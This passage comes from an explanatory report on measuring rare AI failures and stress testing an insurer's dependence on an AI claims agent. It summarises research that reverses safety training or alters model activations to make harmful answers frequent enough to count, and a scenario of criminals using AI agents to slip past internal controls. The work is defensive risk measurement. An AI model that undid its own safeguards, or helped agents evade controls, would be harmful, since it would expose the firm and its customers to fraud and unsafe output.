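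That last limitation is serious. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows mathematically that the forecast tends to be too high in typical cases, which is the safer error. But it can be too low if the test set contains no examples of a rare, failure-prone type of input that will turn up in real use. For the insurer, that type might be hail damage to a new kind of electric car. Schwarzer and Niekum improved the forecasts by training small models to fail more predictably, but a customer that rents its model can't train it this way.

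Other methods make failures more common, measure how often they occur, and use the result to estimate the true rate. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. If a particular harmful answer is 100 times as likely from the altered model as from the original, they count it as one hundredth of an answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000.

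Their results also show that testing a single answer per query can be misleading. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Harmless changes of wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one request may be badly wrong for a similar one.

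Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, start with two versions of a model, from before and after safety training. They reverse the effect of the training, then go further in the same direction, until failures are frequent enough to count. From those failures they calculate how quickly the failure rate changes and extrapolate back to the trained model. One of their tests concerns code that should compare two secret values without leaking information through its running time. Two thousand attempts typically contain no failures, which is too few attempts to measure the rate directly. With about 1,000 labelled answers, they could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer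 Rollouts*, used a related method on a small model.

The insurer can't use these methods itself, because they require access to the model's internals or to the full probabilities for each word. It could ask the provider for such estimates. On its own, it can repeat each test claim a hundred times and apply the method of Jones and colleagues, who also tried it with repeated answers.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare behaviour from a model's replies alone. They split the rare event into more likely steps and multiply the probabilities. For example, if one prompt in ten produces a reply of over 500 words, one in ten of those produces over 1,000, and one in ten of those over 2,000, then one prompt in 1,000 produces over 2,000 words. At each step they generate new prompts close to the ones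 that already gave long replies, so that they don't waste effort on ordinary ones. They estimated the chance of excessively long replies with as few as 200 evaluations. But their prompts are artificial strings of words, and they warn against treating the results as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

Any of these methods can fail to find the rare event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that one existing approach often finds no input that triggers the rarest events, so its estimate is zero. An actuary who receives an estimate of zero should ask how many trials produced it and apply the rule for clean tests.

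### From failure rates to losses

Even if the insurer knew the agent's exact failure rate, it could not estimate how much it might lose without also knowing how long the failure lasts, whether the checker shares it and whether the clerks are taking their daily sample. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes modelling the whole process and borrowing data where none exists for AI.

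Perrier's "lookalike" distribution comes from a comparable process. For a new warehouse robot, it might be the picking times of older machines. The insurer could start with the losses from its human claims handlers. Since AI may also fail in ways that clerks or older machines never did, Perrier adds a small chance of an extreme result:

F_AI = (1 − ε)F + εZ

Here F is the borrowed distribution, Z is a heavy-tailed distribution (one that gives very large losses a substantial probability), and ε is the chance that a loss comes from Z. Experts choose the initial value of ε, and the firm revises it as it gathers its own data.

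The insurer's two risks from the matrix fit this formula. In 98% of years, it loses £0.5 million to small errors. In the other 2%, the large failure also happens and the total loss is £100.5 million. The average loss is £2.5 million a year, although the insurer never loses that amount in any single year.

Risk managers commonly describe such a distribution with two other figures. Value at risk is the loss that the firm will not exceed with a given probability. The insurer's value at risk at 95% is £0.5 million, because its loss is no higher than that in 98% of years. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst cases, here the worst 5% of years:

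(3% × £0.5 million + 2% × £100.5 million) / 5% = £40.5 million

In this way, value at risk at 95% can leave out any disaster with an annual chance below 5%, whatever it costs. Huwyler nevertheless gives it as an example of a basis for setting reserves. An insurer that used it would set aside £0.5 million. Value at risk at 99% is £100.5 million, so the choice of percentage changes the reserve about 200-fold.

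Perrier illustrates the approach with two simulations of an invented delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. The first links these three stages with a copula, a function that combines separate distributions into a joint one and sets how strongly their outcomes move together. The second uses a Markov chain, in which each stage moves between working normally, a minor failure and a major failure with set probabilities. With AI, minor failures become less likely, but a stage can go straight to a major failure without a minor one first. Under "partial" AI, a machine does only the picking.

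| Simulation | Use of AI | Average | Value at risk (95%) | Expected shortfall (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copula | None | 13.0 | 42.8 | 50.5 |
| Copula | Partial | 10.9 | 37.8 | 44.8 |
| Copula | Full | 11.8 | 30.6 | 63.1 |
| Markov chain | None | 39.6 | 91.4 | 129.8 |
| Markov chain | Partial | 40.4 | 127.6 | 165.6 |
| Markov chain | Full | 43.9 | 166.6 | 210.8 |

In the copula simulation, full use of AI lowers value at risk by 29% and raises expected shortfall by 25%. A manager who saw only the first figure would think the business had become safer. In the Markov chain simulation, all three figures get worse as the business uses more AI. Perrier concludes that AI typically lowers the average and makes the tail heavier, but the Markov chain simulation does not support the claim about the average.

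Neither simulation is evidence about real AI systems, because Perrier chose the inputs to show how the method works. Some choices are odd. The rare forecasting errors, which should be extreme, average about 3.7, while ordinary errors in the same AI system are typically about 8. The copula totals also seem to add forecasting errors, which are percentages, to picking and delivery times. The useful part for the insurer is the procedure, which runs the same model with and without AI and compares more than the averages.

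The type of copula matters as well. Perrier uses a Gaussian copula, in which losses become less dependent as they get more extreme. With a correlation of 0.5, if one loss is among its worst 1%, the other is too in about 13% of cases. For the worst 0.1%, this falls to about 5%. But a faulty update that hits both the agent and the checker makes them fail together, however rare it is. The insurer would be better served by the common-cause formula, which keeps the share of joint failures fixed, or by a copula in which extreme losses stay dependent.

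### How fragile the figures are

To choose Z, an actuary often uses a generalised Pareto distribution, the standard model for losses above a high threshold. It has a scale, which sets the general size of the losses, and a shape, which sets how heavy the tail is. For shapes between 0 and 1, the average is:

average = scale / (1 − shape)

With a scale of £1 million, the average loss, measured from the threshold, is £2 million at a shape of 0.5 and £5 million at 0.8. At a shape of 1 or more, the average is infinite. The table compares two such distributions of single losses.

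| Measure | Shape 0.5 | Shape 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss | £0.8 million | £0.9 million |
| Average loss | £2 million | £5 million |
| Value at risk (99%) | £18 million | £49 million |
| Expected shortfall (99%) | £38 million | £248 million |

The median loss is almost the same in both cases, so a short record of losses would look much the same. With 20 losses, the standard error of the estimated shape is about 0.34 if the true value is 0.5, so an estimate of 0.8 would not be unusual. The actuaries would need about 100 to 140 large losses to tell the two shapes apart. At one a year, that would take a century or more, and the insurer will have replaced the agent many times by then.

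Longer records of small errors don't solve this, because the biggest losses determine the average. With a shape parameter of 0.8, the largest 1% of losses contribute about half of the average. A record of 20 losses has an 82% chance of containing none of these losses, so averaging the record usually gives too low a figure.

Expected shortfall is better than value at risk at revealing rare disasters, but it also depends more on the part of the distribution that nobody has observed. In the table, changing the shape multiplies value at risk by less than three and expected shortfall by more than six. The actuaries should therefore report expected shortfall for several plausible shapes, because the board would reasonably take a single figure of "£38 million" to be more precise than it is.

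### Asking experts

When there is too little data, estimates have to rely on judgement. In structured expert judgement, several experts answer separately, give ranges instead of single figures and explain their reasons. In Roger Cooke's well-known version, they first answer test questions whose answers the organiser already knows. The organiser then gives more weight to experts whose ranges usually contain the true answer without being too wide to be useful.

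The insurer could ask each actuary 20 questions that its own records can answer, such as how many duplicate payments the clerks found last March. For each question, the actuary would give a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer. A well-calibrated actuary would miss about two. An actuary who missed nine would almost certainly be overconfident, since a well-calibrated one would miss nine or more less than once in 10,000 attempts. The overconfident actuary's range for a rare failure is probably too narrow as well.

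Such tests have shown considerable overconfidence among specialists in many fields, and weighting people's estimates by their test results has generally worked somewhat better than taking a plain average. But the evidence comes from questions whose answers could be checked later. An actuary's skill at estimating last March's duplicates is only indirect evidence that they can estimate a failure that happens once every 50 years.

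An expert's remaining doubt can also matter more than the estimate. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect expert judgement to remain part of claims about safety, because people can rarely be certain that such claims are true. Suppose an actuary is 99% sure that the agent makes a serious error on fewer than 1 in 100,000 claims. If the actuary is wrong, the rate could in principle be anything up to 100%. The most cautious estimate of the chance of an error on the next claim is therefore:

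1% × 1 + 99% × 0.00001 ≈ 1%

This rate is about 1,000 times the actuary's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the estimate is wrong. The insurer should also ask for an estimate of how high the rate could be in that case.

Estimates improve when people break a failure into parts. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend doing this for AI and writing down the assumptions behind each estimate. Where data are scarce, they prefer broad bands, such as ones spanning a factor of ten, to exact probabilities.

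The actuaries can do this for the wider class of failures that the hail scenario represents. They think a faulty update of this kind happens between once every ten years and once every two years. The clerks' sample lapses for two to six weeks a year. The chance that a faulty update arrives during a lapse is then:

lowest: 0.1 × 2/52 ≈ 0.4% a year, or once in 260 years

highest: 0.5 × 6/52 ≈ 5.8% a year, or once in 17 years

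If each of the 5,600 overpayments costs between £500 and £2,000, the event costs between £2.8 million and £11.2 million. The expected loss is between about £11,000 and £650,000 a year. (The inputs are invented, like the insurer's other figures.)

### When to give a range, or no number

Even a range this wide can settle some decisions. Each day's sample takes about 33 hours of work. Hiring temporary phone staff at £15 an hour, so the clerks can continue sampling, would cost about £2,500 a week. Even at the lowest estimates, the expected loss from a week without the sample is about £5,000. The insurer should therefore pay for the staff, and further work on the probabilities would not change that decision.

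Whether to move the checker to another provider is harder to decide. If the move costs £200,000 a year, that figure falls inside the range, so the insurer has a reason to estimate the inputs more precisely. It can look up how often the sample has lapsed and ask the provider about past faulty updates, which would help with the most uncertain input. Using only the midpoint would hide the fact that the decision depends on these two pieces of information.

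Some respected practitioners reject probabilities for design faults altogether because, as Littlewood and Strigini report, they think demanding such figures wastes resources and tempts people to delude themselves. Littlewood and Strigini disagree, because people who argue about which safety practices work better are already arguing about how often accidents will happen. If a calculation shows that a firm has little reason for confidence in a system, they count that as a benefit of the method.

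Their answer is persuasive where some evidence exists, as it does for the agent's errors on ordinary claims. It is weaker for a failure that would hit every insurer using the same model, because the insurer has no past cases and can't see how its competitors use the model or what the provider plans to change. Suppose one actuary estimates that such a failure happens once in 20 years and the other estimates once in 2,000. Averaging the two annual probabilities gives about 2.5%, or once in 40 years, which is close to the first actuary's estimate and hides their hundredfold disagreement.

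In that case, the actuaries should leave the likelihood blank and record both opinions and the reasons for them. They can still estimate the cost, because they know how many claims the agent decides each day and how much money the insurer holds. If three weeks of wrong payments would use up that money, the board can act without knowing how likely the failure is.

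## How to stress test one organisation's use of AI

A stress test checks whether an organisation can withstand a severe but plausible scenario. The testers assume the failure has already happened, so the insurer can test itself even against failures whose likelihood its actuaries left blank.

UK banks and insurers already have to run such tests on their most important services. The rules come from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises firms' financial soundness, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which protects customers and markets. The PRA's *Operational resilience* sets out the procedure. A firm identifies the services whose disruption could endanger it or its customers, maps what each one depends on and decides how much disruption it can accept. It then chooses scenarios, tests whether it would stay within that limit, records any cases where it would exceed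 it, fixes the weaknesses and tests again. The procedure is not specific to AI, which mainly changes how a firm ranks its dependencies and what it counts as a disruption.

### Mapping the service

The insurer's service is paying claims correctly and promptly. To map the service, the risk manager follows one claim from the customer's first message to the bank transfer and lists everything the claim relies on. The agent, the checker and their provider are already in the register. The new entries include the software that scans invoices, the link to the bank and the roughly 21 clerks who, at ten minutes per claim, could together decide 1,000 claims a day.

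Firms tend to overlook their dependence on staff. HFW's *FCA publishes insights and observations on operational resilience a year on*, a law firm's summary of the FCA's March 2026 review, reports that the regulator criticised maps that focus on technology and praised firms that assess whether too many staff work in one place. If all the insurer's clerks share an office, a flood there removes the human fallback.

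Shelby adds that AI often comes in through a purchased product or one team's project, without anyone adding it to the map. The insurer's phone system, for instance, might use a model from the same provider to route callers. An outage would then disrupt the phones on the day customers most wanted to call.

### The AI Resilience Framework

Shelby proposes a version of this procedure for AI, called the AI Resilience Framework, which is based on the distinction between trustworthy AI and continuity of service. The EU AI Act and NIST's framework mostly cover whether a system is safe, fair, transparent and well documented, while resilience rules cover whether the service continues when the system fails. The insurer's agent could pass every test of accuracy and fairness and still leave customers unpaid when the provider goes offline.

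The framework has five steps: map the AI behind each service, rank it, set tolerances, arrange fallbacks, and add up the dependence on each provider. Shelby ranks the AI by criticality and substitutability. Criticality is how badly the AI's failure would damage an important service. Substitutability is how easily the firm could deliver the service without the AI. Shelby classes a dependency as substitutable if another model or provider could take over with acceptable effort, degradable if a slower or simpler method could, such as manual work or a program with fixed rules, and irreducible if nothing could.

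| | Substitutable | Degradable | Irreducible |
|---|---|---|---|
| High criticality | Tier 2: define and rehearse the fallback | Tier 2: define and rehearse the fallback | Tier 1: inform the board, plan an exit, work to create a substitute |
| Low criticality | Tier 4: ordinary monitoring | Not specified, presumably Tier 4 | Tier 3: contain it and watch for wider use |

Shelby illustrates the tiers with three invented cases. A chatbot that answers customers' first questions is in Tier 2 as long as the firm keeps a contact centre that could take over. If the firm cuts the contact centre to save money, the chatbot moves towards Tier 1 even though its software hasn't changed. A model that monitors payments is in Tier 1 if the firm has scrapped the rules-based program it replaced. In the third case, one provider supplies several tools. Perhaps none is critical alone, but losing all of them at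 once would be serious, so the firm should assess the provider as a whole.

The most useful part is the requirement that fallbacks be real. Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" if it exists on paper but has no staff, skills or practice behind it, and treats the dependency as irreducible even if the register lists a fallback. This catches the common evasion of listing "human oversight" as a control when nobody is prepared to carry it out.

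The framework is still a proposal. Shelby reports no firm that has used it and no evidence that the tiers predict which firms will cope, and acknowledges that the ratings are qualitative. The tiers can also be hard to apply. The insurer's agent is highly critical, and the clerks can replace it for a few days but not for a month. Whether it belongs in Tier 2 or Tier 1 therefore depends on how long the outage lasts, and the insurer can't draw the line between them until it quantifies how much disruption it can bear.

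### Tolerances for delay and for wrong answers

That number is the impact tolerance, the most disruption to a service that an organisation has decided it can accept. The PRA tells firms to set it without considering the cause or probability of a disruption, and to make it apply at peak times as well as on ordinary days. Every tolerance must include a length of time. Firms can add other measures, such as the number of transactions affected, but the FCA's *Operational resilience*, guidance published before the March 2025 compliance deadline, observed that most tolerances were based on time alone.

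The length of an outage is a poor measure on its own for AI, because silent degradation involves no downtime. Shelby therefore wants firms to decide in advance how many wrong answers amount to a failure. UK rules already point this way. According to the PRA, a service that continues without sufficient integrity is outside its tolerance, and firms should test for loss of integrity as well as loss of availability. The gap Shelby describes is therefore partly in firms' experience, since they know how to time an outage but few have had to count wrong decisions made by a system that seems to be working.

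The insurer sets three tolerances, all invented:

- No more than 20,000 claims are waiting.
- No urgent claim, such as one from a family whose home is flooded, waits more than two working days.
- No single fault causes more than 500 extra wrong payments.

In the hail scenario, the faulty update caused 400 overpayments a day, so the insurer would have breached the third tolerance on the second day.

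Tolerances can conflict: stopping the agent prevents more incorrect payments but creates a backlog. The PRA accepts that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for example when a firm can't trust its data. It doesn't want a tolerance to force a firm into a bad decision.

A partial stop may be better than either extreme. In June, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), that includes a gradual handover from the AI system to people among "kill switches". The Bank of Japan (2026) announced the final version in October. In the hail scenario, 8,000 claims arrived each day and half were for hail. If the insurer stopped the agent completely, the clerks would fall behind by 7,000 claims a day and reach the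 limit of 20,000 in 2.9 working days. If it took only the hail claims away from the agent, they would fall behind by 3,000 a day and reach the limit in 6.7 days.

The tolerance for urgent claims defines a minimum service. *The Law of Stop* (2026) proposes legally requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a similar minimum during an AI interruption, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain water supplies. It finds no such duty in existing continuity law or AI law. The UK rules come fairly close for banks and insurers, although each firm chooses its own limit.

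### Sensitivity, scenario and reverse stress tests

Suppose the provider goes offline and stays offline. Of the 4,000 claims that arrive each working day, the clerks decide 1,000, so the backlog grows by 3,000 a day:

working days until the breach = 20,000 / (4,000 − 1,000) ≈ 6.7

In a sensitivity test, the risk manager changes one assumption at a time to see which matters most. In a scenario test, the manager assumes that several things go wrong together, as they would in a real event. The last row of the table is a simple scenario test, and the three rows above it are sensitivity tests.

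| What changes | Growth of the backlog per day | Working days until 20,000 claims are waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,000 | 6.7 |
| Half the clerks are absent | 3,500 | 5.7 |
| 50 temporary claims handlers help from the first day | 600 | 33 |
| Claims double after a hailstorm | 7,000 | 2.9 |
| Claims double and half the clerks are absent | 7,500 | 2.7 |

The insurer loses only one day if half the clerks are absent, because the clerks were handling only a quarter of the claims. It loses nearly four days if there is a hailstorm. A manager who thought of the fallback as a staffing problem would probably have tested for absences but not for a hailstorm.

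Staff absences barely change the total backlog, but they seriously affect the customers in most trouble, whose claims are urgent. If one claim in ten is urgent, 400 urgent claims arrive on a normal day and 800 after a hailstorm. A full team can decide all 800, even while the total backlog breaches its limit. Half a team can decide only 500, so urgent claims build up too.

The PRA suggests building richer scenarios from past incidents and near misses, at the firm or elsewhere, and making them harder by removing more resources or extending the disruption. The FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026) names the 2025 outages at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare as severe but plausible examples. Some industry groups keep libraries of scenarios. The FSB describes one, maintained by the UK's Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group, that added AI in 2026. In one of its scenarios,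 a criminal uses AI agents to get past a firm's internal controls, creates staff accounts and commits large-scale fraud through them. The insurer could adapt this by asking how much its agent would pay out on the word of a fake employee.

A reverse stress test starts from the organisation's failure and works back to what could cause it. Suppose the insurer would fail if it lost £100 million, and that its average payment is £500. (Both figures are invented.) Overpayments like those in the hail scenario, at up to £2,000 each and 400 a day, would take at least 125 working days to add up to £100 million. The risk manager looks for something faster and remembers the smudged quote that an agent read as £4,800 instead of £480. If an update moved the decimal point one place to the right in every payment, the insurer would pay out £20 million a day instead of £2 million. At an extra £18 million a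 day, it would lose £100 million in under six working days.

Somebody would surely notice such a fault sooner, but the exercise also suggests a safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone noticing. The insurer can ask its bank to reject any daily batch of payments above £4 million, which leaves enough room for the doubled claims after a hailstorm. Any fault in the agent would then take at least 25 working days to cost £100 million. The manager probably wouldn't have thought of this by starting from the register, where the biggest entries are for small, long-running overpayments.

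### Discussing an outage and switching the agent off

These figures all assume that the clerks can decide 1,000 claims a day. The insurer cannot test that assumption by calculation alone.

The simplest exercise is a discussion in which managers talk through an outage step by step. It takes an hour or two and reveals missing phone numbers and steps that everyone thought were someone else's job. But the participants can only describe what they believe would happen. *Twelve Quick Tips for Managing IT Disasters in Small Research Software Teams* (2026) recommends a more revealing test. The team gives its newest member the recovery checklist and a copy of the system that is safe to break, and asks them to carry out the plan without help. Each point where they get stuck is a gap in the instructions. The team also times the recovery. If it takes four hours and the target is two, the team has to improve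 the recovery or change the target.

The FCA similarly wants firms to move from desk-based judgements to tests that produce data, such as simulations and real switches to a backup system. The insurer could simulate an outage by having all its clerks work through old claims for a day. This would measure their speed, but without the phone calls, missing documents and worried customers of a real outage. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) points out that fallback procedures have to work when time is short and the person best able to help is busy elsewhere. It suggests that researchers temporarily remove the AI tool to see whether the work continues safely.

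Switching off the agent in a live test would delay real claims, and the PRA warns that a test should not create a material risk of disruption. The insurer can estimate that risk beforehand. In a one-hour test, about 500 claims would arrive and the clerks would decide 125. After a full day, 3,000 claims would be undecided, or 15% of the tolerance. The agent handled 8,000 claims a day in the hail scenario, so it could clear them the next day. The insurer could therefore run a full-day test, provided that it starts with an hour, avoids the hail season and gives someone the authority to end the test early.

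The table shows what the insurer might learn from such a day.

| What the plan assumed | What happened | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The clerks decide 1,000 claims | They decide 800, because four of them no longer have permission to send payments | Restore the permissions and check them every quarter |
| The clerks take urgent claims first | Nobody can pick them out, because the agent does the sorting | Add a question about urgency to the claim form |
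| Customers hear about the delay within an hour | The message goes out at four o'clock, because the agent normally writes and sends such messages | Give the phone team a draft and a separate way to send it |

A discussion would probably have missed the sorting problem, which is likely to be common. *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly*, an opinion piece in American Banker, says that banks often use AI to filter and prioritise large volumes of work before staff see any of it, and have cut back the older methods. Without the filter, staff face the whole volume at once, in no particular order.

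The insurer also needs an exercise for wrong answers. One morning, the risk manager secretly adds six wrong decisions to the clerks' sample of 200, about as many as they would find if 3% of payments were wrong. The manager times how long the head of claims takes to order the agent stopped, then cancels the order. The order must come before the bank sends the second day's payments, because at 400 overpayments a day, those payments would breach the tolerance of 500. An order given that evening, after a day of meetings about whether the alarm is real, would be too late.

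### Recording breaches and choosing repairs

According to HFW, the FCA praised test records that give the reasons for choosing each scenario, the assumptions, the recovery times and any workarounds. The insurer should especially keep the bad results. At 800 claims a day, the backlog would grow by 3,200 and breach the tolerance after 6.3 working days instead of 6.7.

The most embarrassing finding can be less valuable to fix than others. Restoring the four clerks' permissions gains the insurer less than half a day. Suppose that half of all claims are small and simple, and that a program with fixed rules could pay them after checking that the policy is valid. If the program handled 2,000 claims a day and the clerks handled 1,000, the backlog would grow by only 1,000 a day, and the insurer would have 20 working days. It would pay some claims that it should have refused, but it may accept that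 on small claims for a few weeks. Restoring the permissions costs almost nothing, so the insurer should do that as well as use the program.

The FCA calls such measures response plans, because they buy time while someone else works on recovery. In its guidance, the FCA noted limited evidence that firms had tested them. Most firms relied on recovery alone to show that they could stay within tolerance. That is a weak position for a firm that rents its model, because the provider controls recovery.

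The FCA also wants firms to repeat the scenario test before they mark a weakness as resolved. The PRA expects firms that change their operations more often to test more often. With a provider that updates its models about once a month, the insurer can't switch off the agent after every update. It could replay old claims after each update and run the full exercise once a year, or sooner if it changes providers or loses several clerks. The loss of clerks is easy to overlook because it doesn't change the AI.

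### What published tests have found

Firms seldom publish the results of their own exercises, so the evidence on fallbacks comes mostly from research on parts of the problem.

*ContinuityBench* (2026) tests what happens when one provider fails during a conversation and another provider's model takes over. The system forwards the whole conversation to the new model, and the researchers ask a question that the model can answer only from the earlier messages. In a manual audit under heavy load, Claude answered correctly in all ten sampled cases after taking over. Before getting this result, the researchers had to change the order in which providers took over and fix a "retry storm", in which failed requests are repeated so often that they add to the overload. They would not have found the storm by testing one conversation at a time.

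Ten cases is a small sample. If a quarter of all switches lost the context of the conversation, a test of ten would still find no failures about 6% of the time. The test also checks only whether the new model retains the conversation. A replacement agent at the insurer might retain every detail of a claim and still apply the policy differently, so the insurer would have to compare both models' decisions on old claims.

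*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study fallbacks that rely on people. In the model, an organisation decides how much to let its staff practise. The better its automated checker, the less each extra unit of human skill adds while the checker works, so the organisation has less reason to let staff practise. In a numerical example, the organisation with the best checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, and the one with the least informative checker detects 86.8%. When the checkers first fail, the first organisation detects only 21.5% of errors, while the second detects 75.0%.

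These percentages come from chosen inputs and don't measure any real organisation. Gan and Gan cite the Polish colonoscopy study as the closest real observation. After doctors in that study had begun using AI, they found fewer growths when working without it than they had before. The model's reasoning still holds up well, and it doesn't assume complacency. Its managers foresee the loss of skill and accept it because practice costs money.

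The insurer should therefore test whether its clerks still catch errors, as well as how fast they work, because clerks who approve everything could decide far more than 1,000 claims a day. Gan and Gan also describe how staff can catch more errors in an emergency by accepting more false alarms. In their example, raising the share of sound work that staff wrongly flag from 5% to 20% lifts the detection rate at the start of the failure from 21.5% to 50.6%. For the insurer, this would mean holding about 200 valid claims a day for a second look instead of 50, when the clerks have the least time to spare.

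If the insurer starts training people only when the outage begins, they won't be ready for the first weeks. Suppose it needs its clerks to decide 1,000 claims a day throughout a long outage, loses 10% of its remaining capacity each week to exhaustion and resignations, and can't use new recruits until the fifth week. By the fourth week, it has lost 10% three times, so it has to begin with a capacity of 1,372 claims a day (1,372 × 0.9³ ≈ 1,000).

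Some industries set a minimum amount of practice. Gan and Gan report that a licensed US reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep active status. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. The insurer could similarly count a clerk towards the 1,000 claims only if that clerk has recently worked a full day without the agent.

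### How a test can mislead

A firm can pass a test because the scenario was too mild. If the insurer tests a two-day outage, 6,000 claims build up and it passes comfortably, but an outage of two working weeks would leave 30,000. Covington's *UK operational resilience rules* (2026) describes firms that told the FCA they could recover from any scenario, without evidence that they had tested this enough. The FCA questioned whether their boards had enough assurance to approve such a statement. The Investment Association (2024), which represents UK investment managers, published a guide to choosing severe but plausible scenarios, partly to help firms recognise ones that are unlikely to be severe enough. The PRA's remedy is to include some scenarios that the firm expects to fail. A manager learns more from finding that the insurer's limit is 6.7 working days than from seeing it pass.

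Ending the test when the system comes back also understates the disruption. After a six-day outage, the insurer would have 18,000 claims waiting. The agent could clear about 4,000 a day on top of new ones, so some customers would wait another four and a half days. The FCA gives such backlogs as a reason to aim for recovery well before the tolerance runs out.

Announcing the date of a test also distorts it. If the head of claims knows that the agent will be switched off next Tuesday, the best clerks will be at their desks, nobody will be on holiday and Monday's queue will be empty. These are sensible preparations, but they won't happen before a real outage. The insurer could announce only the month, and give the exact day to the few people who need it to protect customers. It could also send the two most experienced clerks home that morning to see whether the others can manage without them.

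A backup from the same provider can pass almost any test and still fail in a real outage. Suppose the insurer rents a third model from its provider as a backup for the agent. If the exercise consists of switching off the agent, the backup takes over within minutes, but the provider is working normally throughout. In November 2026, one incident at Anthropic affected at least five models at once. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, reach a similar conclusion about agents that share a model. They show mathematically that the shared model sets a minimum expected loss in the worst cases, which adding more agents does not lower. Their numbers are only illustrative, but a backup that shares the provider has the same flaw. For a fairer test, the insurer should block every connection to the provider, which would disable the backup and also show whether the phones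 still work.

The insurer's 33 working days still depend on the agency sending all 50 temporary claims handlers. If the outage also stopped the nine other insurers that rely on the agency, each would get ten people if the agency divided its handlers equally, and the insurer's backlog would pass 20,000 after about eight working days. The insurer can't discover this by testing only itself, because the other insurers are working normally during the test.

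## Stress tests run by financial supervisors

A financial supervisor can give ten insurers the same scenario, ask each what it would do and add up the answers. The total can reveal a problem that no insurer could find alone, because each firm's response changes the conditions the others face.

### How firms' reactions add up

Suppose a faulty update costs ten insurers money at the same time, and each plans to raise £50 million by selling corporate bonds. Each holds £1 billion of these bonds, and every £50 million of sales lowers their price by 0.5%. (These figures are invented.)

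| | One insurer sells | Ten insurers sell |
|---|---|---|
| Total sales | £50 million | £500 million |
| Fall in the price | 0.5% | 5% |
| Loss on the £950 million of bonds that each seller keeps | £4.75 million | £47.5 million |

The insurer would fail if it lost £100 million. Its own stress test suggests that it would lose little by selling the bonds, but if all ten insurers sell, it loses nearly £50 million on the bonds it keeps. Some insurers might then sell more to cover their losses, which would lower the price again.

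Reactions can also cancel out, since insurers that use a different model might have spare cash and buy the bonds. The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* gives an example from the UK government bond market. Hedge funds and liability-driven investment funds, which many pension schemes use, both borrow against these bonds. If a shock hits only one group, the other may buy what it sells, and some evidence suggests that hedge funds did this during the 2022 pension scheme crisis. If borrowing becomes harder for both groups, they may all sell at once.

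The Bank calls a test that follows such reactions a system-wide exploratory scenario. Robinson reports in *Geopolitical Threats See Greater Risks To Outlook* that the Bank released the results of the first one with a warning of "a jump to illiquidity" in sterling corporate bonds, meaning sellers could suddenly struggle to find buyers.

### The exercise on private markets

The second exercise, which began in December 2025, concerns private markets, where investors lend to companies or buy them without using a public exchange. According to the Bank of England, 46 institutions are taking part, including banks, institutional investors and 17 asset managers that specialise in these markets.

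The Bank first collected data from the 17 managers on their investments in more than 520 UK companies, whose median debt was about six times their annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Half of the private loans fall due by 2030, when the scenario ends, so the Bank can examine whether the companies could refinance them in a crisis. In the next stage, each institution estimates how a severe recession would affect its investments and describes how it would respond. The Bank combines the answers and expects to publish a final report in the first half of 2027, without identifying individual firms.

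This scenario includes AI as an investment. According to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI’s Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), AI valuations fall and AI development slows during a deep recession that follows a global supply and geopolitical shock. The results therefore probably won't show how much damage a fall in AI valuations would do by itself. Claims Journal also cites people familiar with the Bank of England's plans, who say that turmoil from AI is one of the options for the next system-wide exercise. The Bank has not decided.

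### Three different AI stress tests

An "AI stress test" can mean a test against a fall in the value of AI companies, against attackers who use AI, or against failures in the AI that firms use. A firm could pass any one of these tests and fail the other two.

| What goes wrong | What happens at the invented insurer | Closest UK exercise in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies lose value | Its investments lose money, but its agent works normally | Under way, as part of the private-markets scenario |
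| Attackers use AI | Criminals break into its systems or a supplier's | Planned for 2027 |
| Firms' own AI fails | The agent overpays and the checker passes the payments | A simulated cloud outage and research on trading agents |

A fall in AI valuations could now reach many investors through bonds as well as shares. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, or about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

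The difference between the tests matters in a dispute between the UK's financial authorities and Parliament. In January 2026, MPs on the Treasury Committee recommended that the Bank of England and the FCA run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for "AI-driven market shocks". In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis are valuable for AI but did not promise a separate AI stress test. She said the Bank was analysing a range of economic and market outcomes to inform its stress tests, adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests, and simulating the behaviour of AI trading agents.

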